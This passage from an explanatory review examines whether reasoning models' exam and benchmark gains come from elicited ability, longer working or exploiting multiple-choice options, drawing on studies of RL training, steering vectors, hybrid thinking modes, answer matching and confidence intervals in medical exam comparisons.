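3. ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions make this result harder to interpret, because Yue and colleagues had already accepted that imitation can add ability. But the teacher supplied only 20 examples a round, and most of the training used the model's own attempts.

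Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inventing problems that a model cannot have been trained on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies. After training in stages, a model solved the whole family. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controls what a model learns at every stage of its training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in pre-training. It gave no gain on tasks that were familiar or far too hard.

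*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results with those of Yue and colleagues, which they can seem to contradict. A long solution works only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. For example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training can therefore let a model solve problems that were practically out of reach, even if it teaches the model no new kind of step.

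On this account, drawing out existing ability and improving it are hard to separate on long problems. The model still needs to have the individual steps to build on. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that developers can supply missing steps through further text training before reinforcement learning begins.

### What training changes inside the model

Comparing scores reveals nothing about how training changes a model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and a reasoning model from simple parts. Their method has four steps:

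1. Collect solutions from the reasoning model and use a small network to sort its internal activity, sentence by sentence, into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each category, find a steering vector, which is a pattern that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal activity.
3. Let the base model write a solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, use the reasoning model's internal activity to pick a category, and apply that category's vector to the base model.
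4. Calculate how much of the gap the steered base model closes.

share recovered = (steered score − base score) ÷ (reasoning score − base score)

Venhoff and colleagues compared models with and without steering against their reasoning counterparts, using nine pairs of models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and three mathematics tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% alone and 81.8% with steering. Its reasoning counterpart scored 95.8%, so steering closed 60% of the gap.

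| How the reasoning model learned | Pairs | Average share recovered | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 4 | About 76% | 49% to 107% |
| Imitating R1's solutions | 4 | About 11% | −9% to 32% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 1 | About 20% | 14% to 29% |

The 11% is the paper's own figure. A plain average of the individual results is closer to 8%.

For the models trained only by reinforcement learning, steering affected 5% to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues infer that these models had mostly learned when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already had, whereas models trained by imitation had learned new kinds. Control tests suggest that the choice of reasoning matters. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but picking categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Steering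 with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Small models and easier problems raise the 76% average considerably. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on the two harder tests, steering recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap, which leaves about half unexplained. The steered model also depends on the reasoning model throughout, so a base model could not get these results unaided.

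All the models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, so a larger allowance cannot explain the reasoning models' lead. But the limit also excludes the very long solutions that those models write on the hardest problems. Many well-known reasoning models learn from both examples and rewards, as R1 did, so they may resemble QwQ-32B more than the models behind the 76% figure. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could also reflect a weakness in the steering method.

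### Splitting a gap with Qwen models

A hybrid model offers a simpler way to divide a gap, which Epoch AI used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, give figures that allow the same kind of split for Alibaba's models on GPQA:

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 47.9% | 1,365 |
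| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 59.1% | 7,451 |

The gap is 29 points. About 18 of them appear with thinking off, and turning thinking on adds another 11 but uses more than five times as many tokens. The 18 points might seem to come from training and the 11 from longer working.

The split is only suggestive, because the two models are from different generations. Qwen3-8B had different pre-training and is slightly larger, so it might have beaten the older model without any reasoning training. The older model's score may also be too low. The same study reports 59.9% for it on MATH500 in one set of results and 75.4% in another, so the way it was tested affected its score.

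Hybrid models also still reason with thinking turned off. In that setting, Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 616 times in its GPQA answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never did. Another model classified at least 92% of the answers from three Qwen3 models with thinking off as containing some reasoning.

The two modes can also affect each other during training. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) found in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* that adding more short answers to the training data made the thinking mode less accurate. A hybrid model's two scores may therefore differ from those of two models trained separately.

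In another experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided the difference between generations by training three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, the version trained only on short answers scored 53.1%, using 430 tokens per answer. The hybrid version scored 77.4% with thinking off and 86.1% with it on. Most of the gain again appeared with thinking off, but the hybrid then wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, about seven times as many as the short-answer version. A different training recipe cut this to 586 tokens, and the score with thinking off fell to 63.6%. Much of the apparent effect of training therefore probably came from writing longer answers.

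The content of a model's working matters as well as its length. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open reasoning models answer GPQA Diamond questions when given different amounts of their own working. The models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with none of it, and between 49.0% and 73.1% with all of it. Random text of the same length made almost no difference, and working from another question often lowered the score. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the low scores were due to the test conditions rather than the models' limits.

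### Asking for steps on a finance exam

Prompting is the easiest way to draw out ability a model already has, and a study of professional exams shows how its effect has changed. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 980 practice questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which has three levels. They asked each model either for the answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

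| Model | Level I, answer only | Level I, steps | Level II, answer only | Level II, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 80.9% | 55.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Grok 4 | 94.8% | 95.9% | 85.2% | 86.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-4 gained 7.6 points on Level I and 14.2 on Level II, which turned its fail on Level II into a pass. The instruction adds little for the reasoning models because they already reason before they answer. Their scores on these multiple-choice questions rose or fell by a point or two, which is within the normal variation between runs.

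The prompt closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at each level. Reasoning training cannot explain all of the rest, since more than two years of other improvements also separate the models. Asking for steps still helped some reasoning models on written answers at Level III. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, though Patel and colleagues warn that the automated grader may favour longer answers.

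### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Exam questions often test knowledge, and for these questions elicitation means helping the model recall facts it already stores. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrid models on 2,000 factual questions with thinking on and off, allowing up to 100 attempts per question. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, repeated attempts with thinking off should have closed the gap between the two modes. Instead, the gap persisted and often widened. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts.

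The models had no access to outside sources, so the extra facts must have come from their own weights. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered most of the improvement when it was given the related facts it had written while thinking. But answers were more likely to be false when the thinking contained invented facts.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

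These results support the elicitation view, but they also show a limit of pass@k. A model can have the ability to answer a question and still fail in 100 direct attempts, so failure at large k is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Success at large k can also be weak evidence of ability.

### Why a low score may not be reassuring

Elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, which are used to determine whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. The relevant measure is the most a determined person could get out of the model, and a score at low effort or from the chat version is only a lower bound on that. None of the five models that Ballon and colleagues tested got more than 42.3% on GPQA Diamond without working, but the best got 73.1% with it. A safety test run only without working would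 have badly underestimated these models.

To get closer to the upper limit, testers need to use the highest effort setting, raise the token limit until scores stop improving, try several prompts, and give the model any tools an attacker would have. The AI Security Institute found that a larger computation budget changes how difficult a task an agent can solve, which is a reason to report scores at several budgets. If the model's weights are public, testers should also consider further training, because anyone can turn a downloaded chat model into a reasoning model.

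How many attempts to count depends on whether the user can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attack has worked and try again, so pass@k at a large k is a reasonable measure of the risk. Someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may have no safe or cheap way to check them, so pass@1 is more relevant. The difference can be large. In one comparison by Yue and colleagues, trained models scored more than 40 points lower in a single attempt than their base model did in 256 attempts.

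Models do not always score highest at maximum effort. Ballon and colleagues found that between 7% and 11% of GPQA Diamond answers changed from right to wrong as the models went from no working to full working. Testers therefore need to compare effort settings and repeat the best one on new questions, in case its score was partly luck.

Testing a model as deployed instead aims to measure what ordinary users will get. This calls for the product's default effort, its usual instructions and safeguards, and normally a single attempt. A high-effort score could overstate the product's everyday performance. If someone can change the settings, the model may also be less safe than its default score suggests.

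## The case that the gap partly measures skill at multiple-choice tests

A model can choose the right letter on a multiple-choice exam without solving the problem. The options contain information that a model can use if it reasons after seeing them. If reasoning models do this better than chat models, multiple-choice scores overstate their lead, and the gap should shrink when researchers remove the options.

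In the genetics problem above, a model that omits the final doubling gets 19/400 and would submit that wrong answer in free-text format. When the options are shown, it can find that 38/400 is double its result and check for a missing factor of two. On other questions, a model can substitute each option into an equation to see which fits, or reject three absurd options without working out why the fourth is right.

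### Scores with and without the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Eleven were reasoning models, among them OpenAI's o3, three sizes of Qwen3 and three smaller models trained on R1's output. The 16 chat models included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The researchers kept the content of each question and its right answer, and changed what the model saw and when:

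| What the model sees | What it does | What can raise its score |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options together | Reasons, then picks an option | Solving, guessing and using the options |
| Question only | Reasons, then writes an answer | Solving |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Picks an option at once | Solving, guessing and matching its result to an option |
| Options only | Reasons, then picks an option | Guessing and using the options |

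Some runs also replaced one option with "No other option is correct". On four-option questions, the new option took the place of the right answer a quarter of the time, so a model that always chose it would do no better than guessing.

Options raise a model's score even if it uses them only to guess. Suppose a model solves some of the questions and guesses blindly on the others. With k options, it gets 1/k of those others right, so its expected score is:

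free-text score + (1 − free-text score) ÷ k

If a model guesses at random among four options on every question it would miss in free-text form, its expected multiple-choice score is 0.75 × the free-text score + 0.25. A model that scores 60% on free text would therefore be expected to score 70% on multiple choice. If it scores 85% instead, guessing doesn't explain the additional 15 points, which Raman and colleagues call exploitation.

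A large remainder for a reasoning model does not by itself mean that multiple choice overstates its lead, as an invented example shows:

| Invented example | Free text | Free text plus guessing | Multiple choice | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 7.5 points |
| Reasoning model | 60% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 7.5 points | 15 points | 7.5 points |

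Guessing alone narrows the gap, in the example from 10 points to 7.5, because the weaker model has more questions left to guess on. Multiple choice exaggerates the lead only when the reasoning model's extra use of the options widens the gap by more than guessing narrows it. In the example, that extra use accounts for half of the 15-point gap, enough to outweigh the effect of guessing.

Nearly every model that Raman and colleagues tested gained more from seeing the answer options than guessing could explain. Before any correction for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. After the correction, the remaining gain was generally larger for reasoning models.

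One innocent explanation for a model being right with options and wrong without them is that it makes a small error and then picks the option closest to its result. This accounted for only about 23% of such cases for reasoning models. It was much more common in some chat models, at 59% to 86% for the three Gemma models.

The remainder is still a poor measure of skill with options, because scores have a ceiling. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. A stronger model therefore has a smaller remainder because it does better in free text. The best of them, o3, scored 77.3% in free text, or 83% after the guessing correction for four options, so its remainder could not exceed 17 points. Small reasoning models had several of the largest remainders, which would be odd if the remainder depended on skill alone.

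The free-text scores may also be too low. A program graded the answers by comparing numbers and simplified formulas with the key, so it could reject a right answer in an unexpected form. Some questions are also vague without the options, which indicate what kind of answer the examiner wants. These problems would exaggerate the benefit of options for both kinds of model, though not necessarily by the same amount.

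Raman and colleagues also estimated how much models gain from working on the question and options together, beyond what the options alone give away. In simplified form, the calculation is:

(score with question and options − options-only score) − (score with late options − guessing score)

With invented scores of 90%, 35%, 65% and 25%, the result is (90 − 35) − (65 − 25), or 15 points. For the score with late options, the researchers counted a question as right if the model had either solved it in free text or chosen correctly once the options appeared. This gave models credit for answers they had found but failed to match to a letter.

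Most reasoning models cannot take this test properly because they start reasoning again when the options appear, but users can turn off Qwen3's thinking for the final step. All but one of the models tested gained from seeing the options early, and the Qwen3 models gained more than any chat model. This is more direct evidence that reasoning models make better use of options, but it comes from a single model family. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options.

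o1-preview has a large lead over GPT-4o on AIME, which has no answer options, so skill with options cannot explain that gap. Reasoning also helped Boizard and colleagues' student models most on open-ended questions. Skill with options therefore explains at most part of the gap on multiple-choice tests.

### Answering without the question

Options-only tests ask models to pick from four possible answers without seeing the question, so a score reliably above 25% means the options contain clues. In the study by Raman and colleagues, every reasoning model beat every chat model on this test. Qwen3 32B scored highest, 13 points above guessing. Some benchmarks were especially easy to exploit. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without seeing a question.

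Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found a much weaker link between reasoning and this ability. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, ARC (school science) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects), giving 36 combinations of model and test. Each model answered with and without reasoning. The researchers controlled this through the model's effort setting or, if it had none, the prompt.

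With full questions, reasoning raised accuracy in most of the 36 combinations. The paper gives the number as 27 in one place and 25 in another, where it counts significant gains. With only the options, reasoning raised accuracy in 15. Balepur and colleagues print exact options-only scores for six of the models:

| Model | ARC, answer only | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, answer only | MMLU, with reasoning |
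|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

All six models score far above guessing even without reasoning, and reasoning adds between two and three points on average. GPT-4.1, a chat model, does about as well as the reasoning models.

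The two studies may seem to disagree because they made different comparisons. Raman and colleagues compared different models, whereas Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself. A reasoning model could be better at reading answer options because of its greater knowledge or its training, and it could keep that advantage with thinking turned off. Many of the chat models in the first study were also small or old, unlike GPT-4.1.

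Balepur and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training more directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in two ways, once to give the right answer directly and once, by reinforcement learning, to reason before answering. When shown only the answer options, both versions did better than guessing, but the reasoning version was not much better than the direct one. Reasoning training helped more when the model could also see the question. This is evidence from only one small model, but it suggests that reasoning training mostly improves work on the problem itself.

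When GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 ran at higher reasoning effort, they wrote significantly more, but their options-only accuracy did not rise significantly. Their accuracy on full questions didn't either, so this does not show that options-only answers are a special case.

Without reasoning, a few models scored almost as well on SuperGPQA from the options alone as from the full question. Much of their full-question score could therefore have come from clues in the options. With reasoning, their full-question score was clearly higher than their options-only score. Reasoning made these models depend more on the question, the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly taught test-taking tricks.

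Models can also use knowledge when they answer from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues read 180 answers that three models gave to ARC questions after seeing only the options, and classified the methods the models used. Some were shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or tried to work out the missing question.

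In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the answer choices oil, coal, trees and aluminum. It identified trees as the only renewable resource, guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. This takes knowledge of the subject as well as of exams. When models guessed the question and then answered correctly, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when they answered wrongly. No guess reproduced the original wording exactly, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule out contamination.

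Shallow methods were linked to wrong answers on ARC, but no method predicted success or failure on MMLU. The analysis also assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects how it chose its answer. The researchers tested this assumption in several ways, including by planting oddities such as a duplicate answer among the options. The models always either mentioned the change or switched to another answer. The researchers treat the written reasoning as soft evidence.

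Inferring the question from the answer options takes skill, but the options still give a model help that it would not have in free text. Someone who asks an assistant to name a renewable resource does not supply four possible answers. Raman and colleagues cite a study of user conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A high options-only score therefore means that the test provides help that is rare in ordinary use, whether or not the model used it cleverly.

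Subtracting a model's options-only score from its ordinary score also doesn't show how much of the ordinary score it truly earned, because a model that can infer a question from its options might have solved the same question directly. Balepur and colleagues still found some shallow reasoning when they gave the models the full ARC and MMLU questions, but the models usually used it as a final check after solving the problem.

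### Taking away the right answer

If reasoning models lead because they are good at spotting the right option, their lead should shrink when that option is missing. In the options-only tests by Raman and colleagues, the reasoning models' advantage over chat models fell from 12.6% to 5.3% when "No other option is correct" was among the choices. Part of the reason is that reasoning models chose this option 56% of the time, compared with 30% for chat models, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their working, the reasoning models often treated the question as a trick.

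Evidence from full questions points the other way. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the replacement was correct in 68 of them. Six models, all told to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points. The four chat models lost between 26 and 38. On average, the reasoning models led by about 7 points on the original questions and 29 on the altered ones. If their original lead had come from recognising the right option, it should have shrunk on the altered questions. Each question is worth about 1.5 points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large.

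A wider set of tests gives a less tidy result. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same change to more than 13,000 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private Spanish university entrance exam. They ran 16 models in English and Spanish and report each fall as a share of the original score, with a range from 10% to 93%. In percentage points, the results for five models on the English version of MMLU are:

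| Model | Type | Original | Right answer replaced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Reasoning | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 89% | 65% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 84% | 58% | 26 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 86% | 40% | 46 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Chat | 78% | 30% | 48 points |

DeepSeek-R1 70B is a Llama model trained on R1's output, so the chat version of Llama 3 70B is a fairly close comparison. The chat model started 6 points ahead of the reasoning model and ended 30 points behind. But o3-mini lost almost as much as GPT-4o, and on the Spanish version of MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 70B lost 28 points, slightly more than GPT-4o's 26. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later version of the work, concludes that models trained to reason have substantially smaller drops. This is true compared with most of the chat models, but hardly true compared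 with GPT-4o.

Scores on this test can fall for reasons other than reliance on memory or a lack of reasoning. On ordinary exams, "none of the others" is usually wrong, so a model may have learned to avoid it. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 9%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was avoiding the option. The chat models in this study were also not told to reason step by step, and a model needs some working to reject every other option. Bedi and colleagues gave that instruction to every model, which makes their comparison of reasoning and chat models fairer.

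Always making the replacement correct creates the opposite problem. A model that tends to choose "none of the others" scores well whether or not it has checked the alternatives. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to choose this option when they are not shown the question, which could explain some of the reasoning models' smaller drops in score.

Figures from Raman and colleagues help to show whether models chose the replacement option out of habit or judgement, because it was sometimes wrong. When the right answer was missing, DeepSeek-R1 70B correctly chose the replacement 58% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. When the right answer was present, it wrongly chose the replacement 6% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama. Because DeepSeek-R1 did better in both cases, a general tendency to choose the replacement cannot explain its lead. It still answered wrongly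 in 42% of the cases where the right answer was missing.

Other reasoning models did worse. QwQ-32B chose the replacement 36% of the time when it was correct and 37% of the time when it was wrong, so it could not tell the difference. Noticing a missing answer seems to depend on the model and its training, and writing out long reasoning is not enough to give a model this ability.

Making a test harder may also widen the gap between models if the stronger ones were already close to a perfect score. On the original medical questions, o3-mini got 65 of 68 right, so its lead could hardly have been larger. The wider gap on the altered questions is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models did not depend entirely on seeing a familiar answer, but it does not measure the true size of their advantage.

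### Harder options and open answers

One common remedy is to write more wrong options and make them more plausible, as the developers of MMLU-Pro did. Raman and colleagues checked whether this stops models from using clues in the options. To compare MMLU-Pro with the original MMLU, they put options-only scores on a scale that allows for the number of options, k:

(k × options-only accuracy − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

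A value of 0 means accuracy no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy without seeing the question. An accuracy of 19% with ten options and an accuracy of 32.5% with four options both give a value of 0.1.

MMLU-Pro was harder than MMLU for most models to exploit, although two Mistral chat models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Nearly all chat models still scored between 0.05 and 0.1 on this scale for MMLU-Pro, and the reasoning models extracted more information from its options than chat models did from MMLU's. Adding difficult options reduces how much the options reveal about the answer but does not eliminate the problem, and it may leave reasoning models with more of an advantage.

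A single bad option can give away the answer, and rewriting that option can help. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

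Answer matching removes the options altogether. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe three steps:

1. Give the model the question without its options.
2. Let it write an answer in its own words.
3. Give that answer and the reference answer to another language model, which decides whether they match.

The reference answer to the genetics problem is 38/400. A model might write "9.5%" or "19 in 200", and the grading model should accept either, whereas a program looking for the text "38/400" would reject both. An answer of 19/400 would be wrong, and the model would have no list of options to alert it to the mistake.

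Chandak and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with human grading. So did the verdicts of a language model that judged answers without a reference answer, so the grading model needs one. Several models' rankings changed significantly when answer matching replaced multiple choice. These changes mean that answer options help some models more than others, but they do not establish that reasoning models lose the most when the options are removed.

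Free-text answers also show what mistake a model made. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its mistake. A model that chooses 20/400 in the genetics problem may have confused people with alleles, or it may have calculated a different number and picked the nearest option.

The method has limits of its own. Many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. Raman and colleagues removed such questions from MMLU-Pro, which left 7,130 of 12,032, and the discarded questions may differ from the rest in subject or difficulty. Other questions have several defensible answers and no single best one without the options. The grading model can also make mistakes or favour certain writing styles.

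Answer matching also gives full credit to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* describes a stricter test, in which 21 models had to choose an answer and justify their verdict on every option. The questions came from GPQA and from a set of 500 about Amazon's cloud services. Scores were 10 to 45 points lower than when only the final answer was graded. Since all 21 models lost points, ordinary multiple choice appears to inflate scores in general, which is a separate problem from inflating reasoning models' scores more than chat models' scores.

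## Can published exam comparisons credit the gap to reasoning?

Removing the answer options improves the test but does not make the two models comparable. In most published exam studies, the reasoning model is also newer than the chat model, often larger, and built from different training data. The prompt may also suit one model better. Such a study can show that one product beats another, but not how much of the difference comes from reasoning. Two medical studies from 2026 show this problem in detail.

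### A kidney exam and two generations of models

Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, tested four models on 209 questions that the Japanese Society of Nephrology sets for specialists renewing their certification. The questions date from 2014 to 2023, and a specialist needs 60% to earn credit. Each model answered every question once, in Japanese.

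| Company | Reasoning model | Chat model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 87.6% | GPT-4o, 69.9% | 18 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.7% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 62.7% | 21 points |

Because the models answered the same questions, the researchers could compare them question by question. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were both right on 139 questions and both wrong on 19, so these 158 questions don't show which model is better. Only GPT-5 was right on 44 of the other 51, and only GPT-4o on the remaining 7. If the models were equally good, which one was right on each of these 51 questions would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that 51 tosses would split at least this unevenly is about one in eight million (McNemar's exact test).

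GPT-5 alone was right on 44 questions and GPT-4o alone on 7, an odds ratio of 6.29. Overall, GPT-5 got only a quarter more questions right than GPT-4o, so the ratio does not mean it was six times as accurate. For Google's models the split was 51 to 7, an odds ratio of 7.29.

Pairing also narrows the margin of error. If only the first model is right on b questions, only the second on c, and there are n questions in all:

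standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For the OpenAI pair, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 24 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate exams would widen the interval to 10–25 points.

Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, but several others are. The version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and that of GPT-4o from November 2024. Google's pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, differs in both generation and product line, since Flash is the company's lighter, faster line. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from its comparison of reasoning settings because they are different models, even though they belong to the same generation.

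Kitano and colleagues also sorted the questions by what they demand, which gives some indication of where each lead came from:

| Type of question | Number | GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 108 | 16 points | 24 points |
| Interpretation | 56 | 16 points | 16 points |
| Problem-solving | 45 | 24 points | 20 points |

If working through steps produced the gap, the lead should be smallest on recall questions. Google's lead was largest on those questions, perhaps because the newer and probably larger model stores more medical facts. This is only a hint, because Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking can also help a model retrieve facts it already has. OpenAI's figures look more like an effect of reasoning. GPT-5's advantage was also significantly greater on questions about patients than on general ones. But the differences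 between its three leads in the table could easily be due to chance.

An earlier result on the same exam shows how much chat models can improve without reasoning training. Kitano and colleagues cite a study in which o1 pro scored 81.3% and GPT-4 scored 51.2%. GPT-4o's 69.9% is about 19 points above GPT-4's score, and GPT-5 is about 18 points above GPT-4o. The two studies may not have used exactly the same questions, but moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, both chat models, seems to have raised the score as much as moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the gap that supposedly measures reasoning.

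Model size also affects scores. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. Google's MedGemma has two versions from May 2025. The one with 27 billion parameters scored 84.7% and the one with 4 billion scored 78.1%, a gap of nearly 7 points.

Kitano and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of reasoning. They use "reasoning model" as a descriptive label that "does not imply causal attribution", and they list model generation, release timing, scale, architecture and training as other possible causes. They also tested GPT-5 four months after the other models. They recommend that future studies compare different reasoning settings of one model at the same time.

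### A gastroenterology exam and one weak chat model

In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, Simsek, Vanek and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from a smaller gap. They gave five models 203 practice questions for a European specialist exam and asked each question five times, for 1,015 answers per model.

| Model | Group | Right answers out of 1,015 | Accuracy |
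|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | 853 | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 829 | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 802 | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chat | 784 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chat | 695 | 68.5% |

The headline result is that reasoning models scored 81.5% and the others 75.8%:

- reasoning models: (853 + 802) ÷ 2,030 = 81.5%
- chat models: (829 + 784 + 695) ÷ 3,045 = 75.8%
- chat models without Gemini: (829 + 784) ÷ 2,030 = 79.5%

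Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap falls from 5.7 points to 2.1. There is no principled reason to exclude Gemini, but a finding about reasoning in general should not depend so heavily on one of three chat models. GPT-4o, a chat model, also beat DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

Low-scoring chat models can also widen the gap within a single subject. Simsek and colleagues report a 20-point advantage for reasoning models on disorders of the biliary tract (90.0% to 69.8%), based on only 15 questions. GPT-4o, a chat model, scored 90.7%, above R1's 86.7%, but Llama and Gemini scored about 60% and pulled the chat average down.

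The study also gets release dates and sizes wrong for several models, which makes the gap harder to interpret. It dates DeepSeek-R1 to December 2023 and gives it 67 billion parameters, although DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with 671 billion. It dates o1 to September 2023, a year before even the preview version appeared, and GPT-4o to May 2023, a year too early. It lists Llama 3.1 405B with 70 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. A reader who used these details to check whether age or size could explain the gap would get the wrong answer. The errors also leave some doubt about which versions the researchers tested.

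### Repeated answers are not new questions

Simsek and colleagues give o1's accuracy a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 86.3%. That is about 2.3 points either side, which is what the usual formula gives for 1,015 independent answers:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of answers)

The answers were far from independent, since o1 gave the same answer all five times on 199 of the 203 questions. Repeating a question therefore added almost no information about how o1 would do on other questions from the same field. Using 203 in the formula instead of 1,015 gives a margin of 5.0 points and an interval from about 79% to 89%. Simsek and colleagues report an interval of almost exactly this width in another table, which scores each model's most common answer to each question.

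*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a general remedy, the clustered standard error. It treats the exam's questions as a sample from all those the examiners might have asked, and allows for correlation between answers to the same question. It equals the ordinary standard error if those answers are unrelated, and is √5, or about 2.2, times as large if five answers to each question always agree, which is the correction o1's score needs. The simplest way to apply this to repeated runs is to average each question's answers and then calculate the standard error across questions.

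The same problem arises when several questions share a passage or a patient. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Kitano and colleagues did account for clustering in their main analysis, because some of the kidney questions described the same patient.

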